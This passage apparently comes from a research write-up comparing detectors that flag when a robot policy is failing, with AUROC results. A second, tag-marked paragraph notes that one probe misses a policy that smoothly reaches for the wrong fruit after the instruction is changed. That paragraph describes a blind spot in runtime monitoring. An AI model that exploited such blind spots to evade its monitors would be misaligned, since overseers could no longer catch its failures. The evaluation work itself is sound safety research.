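The criticism about memorisation applies most to the Mahalanobis distance. The VAE lost some accuracy on individual steps but almost none over whole runs, where it was mediocre on both sets of tasks. The progress probe beat the VAE on held-out tasks, but SAFE-MLP did better than both. When Bhardwaj and colleagues instead held out two of the four kinds of disturbance, the probe, which had not been trained on any disturbed images, beat SAFE-MLP over whole runs, with an AUROC of 0.960 compared with 0.894.

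Using the probe requires knowing how long a task usually takes, and the probe can miss a robot that is smoothly doing the wrong thing. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in the instruction, the policy reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. The detection probe gave almost the same readings for changed and original instructions.
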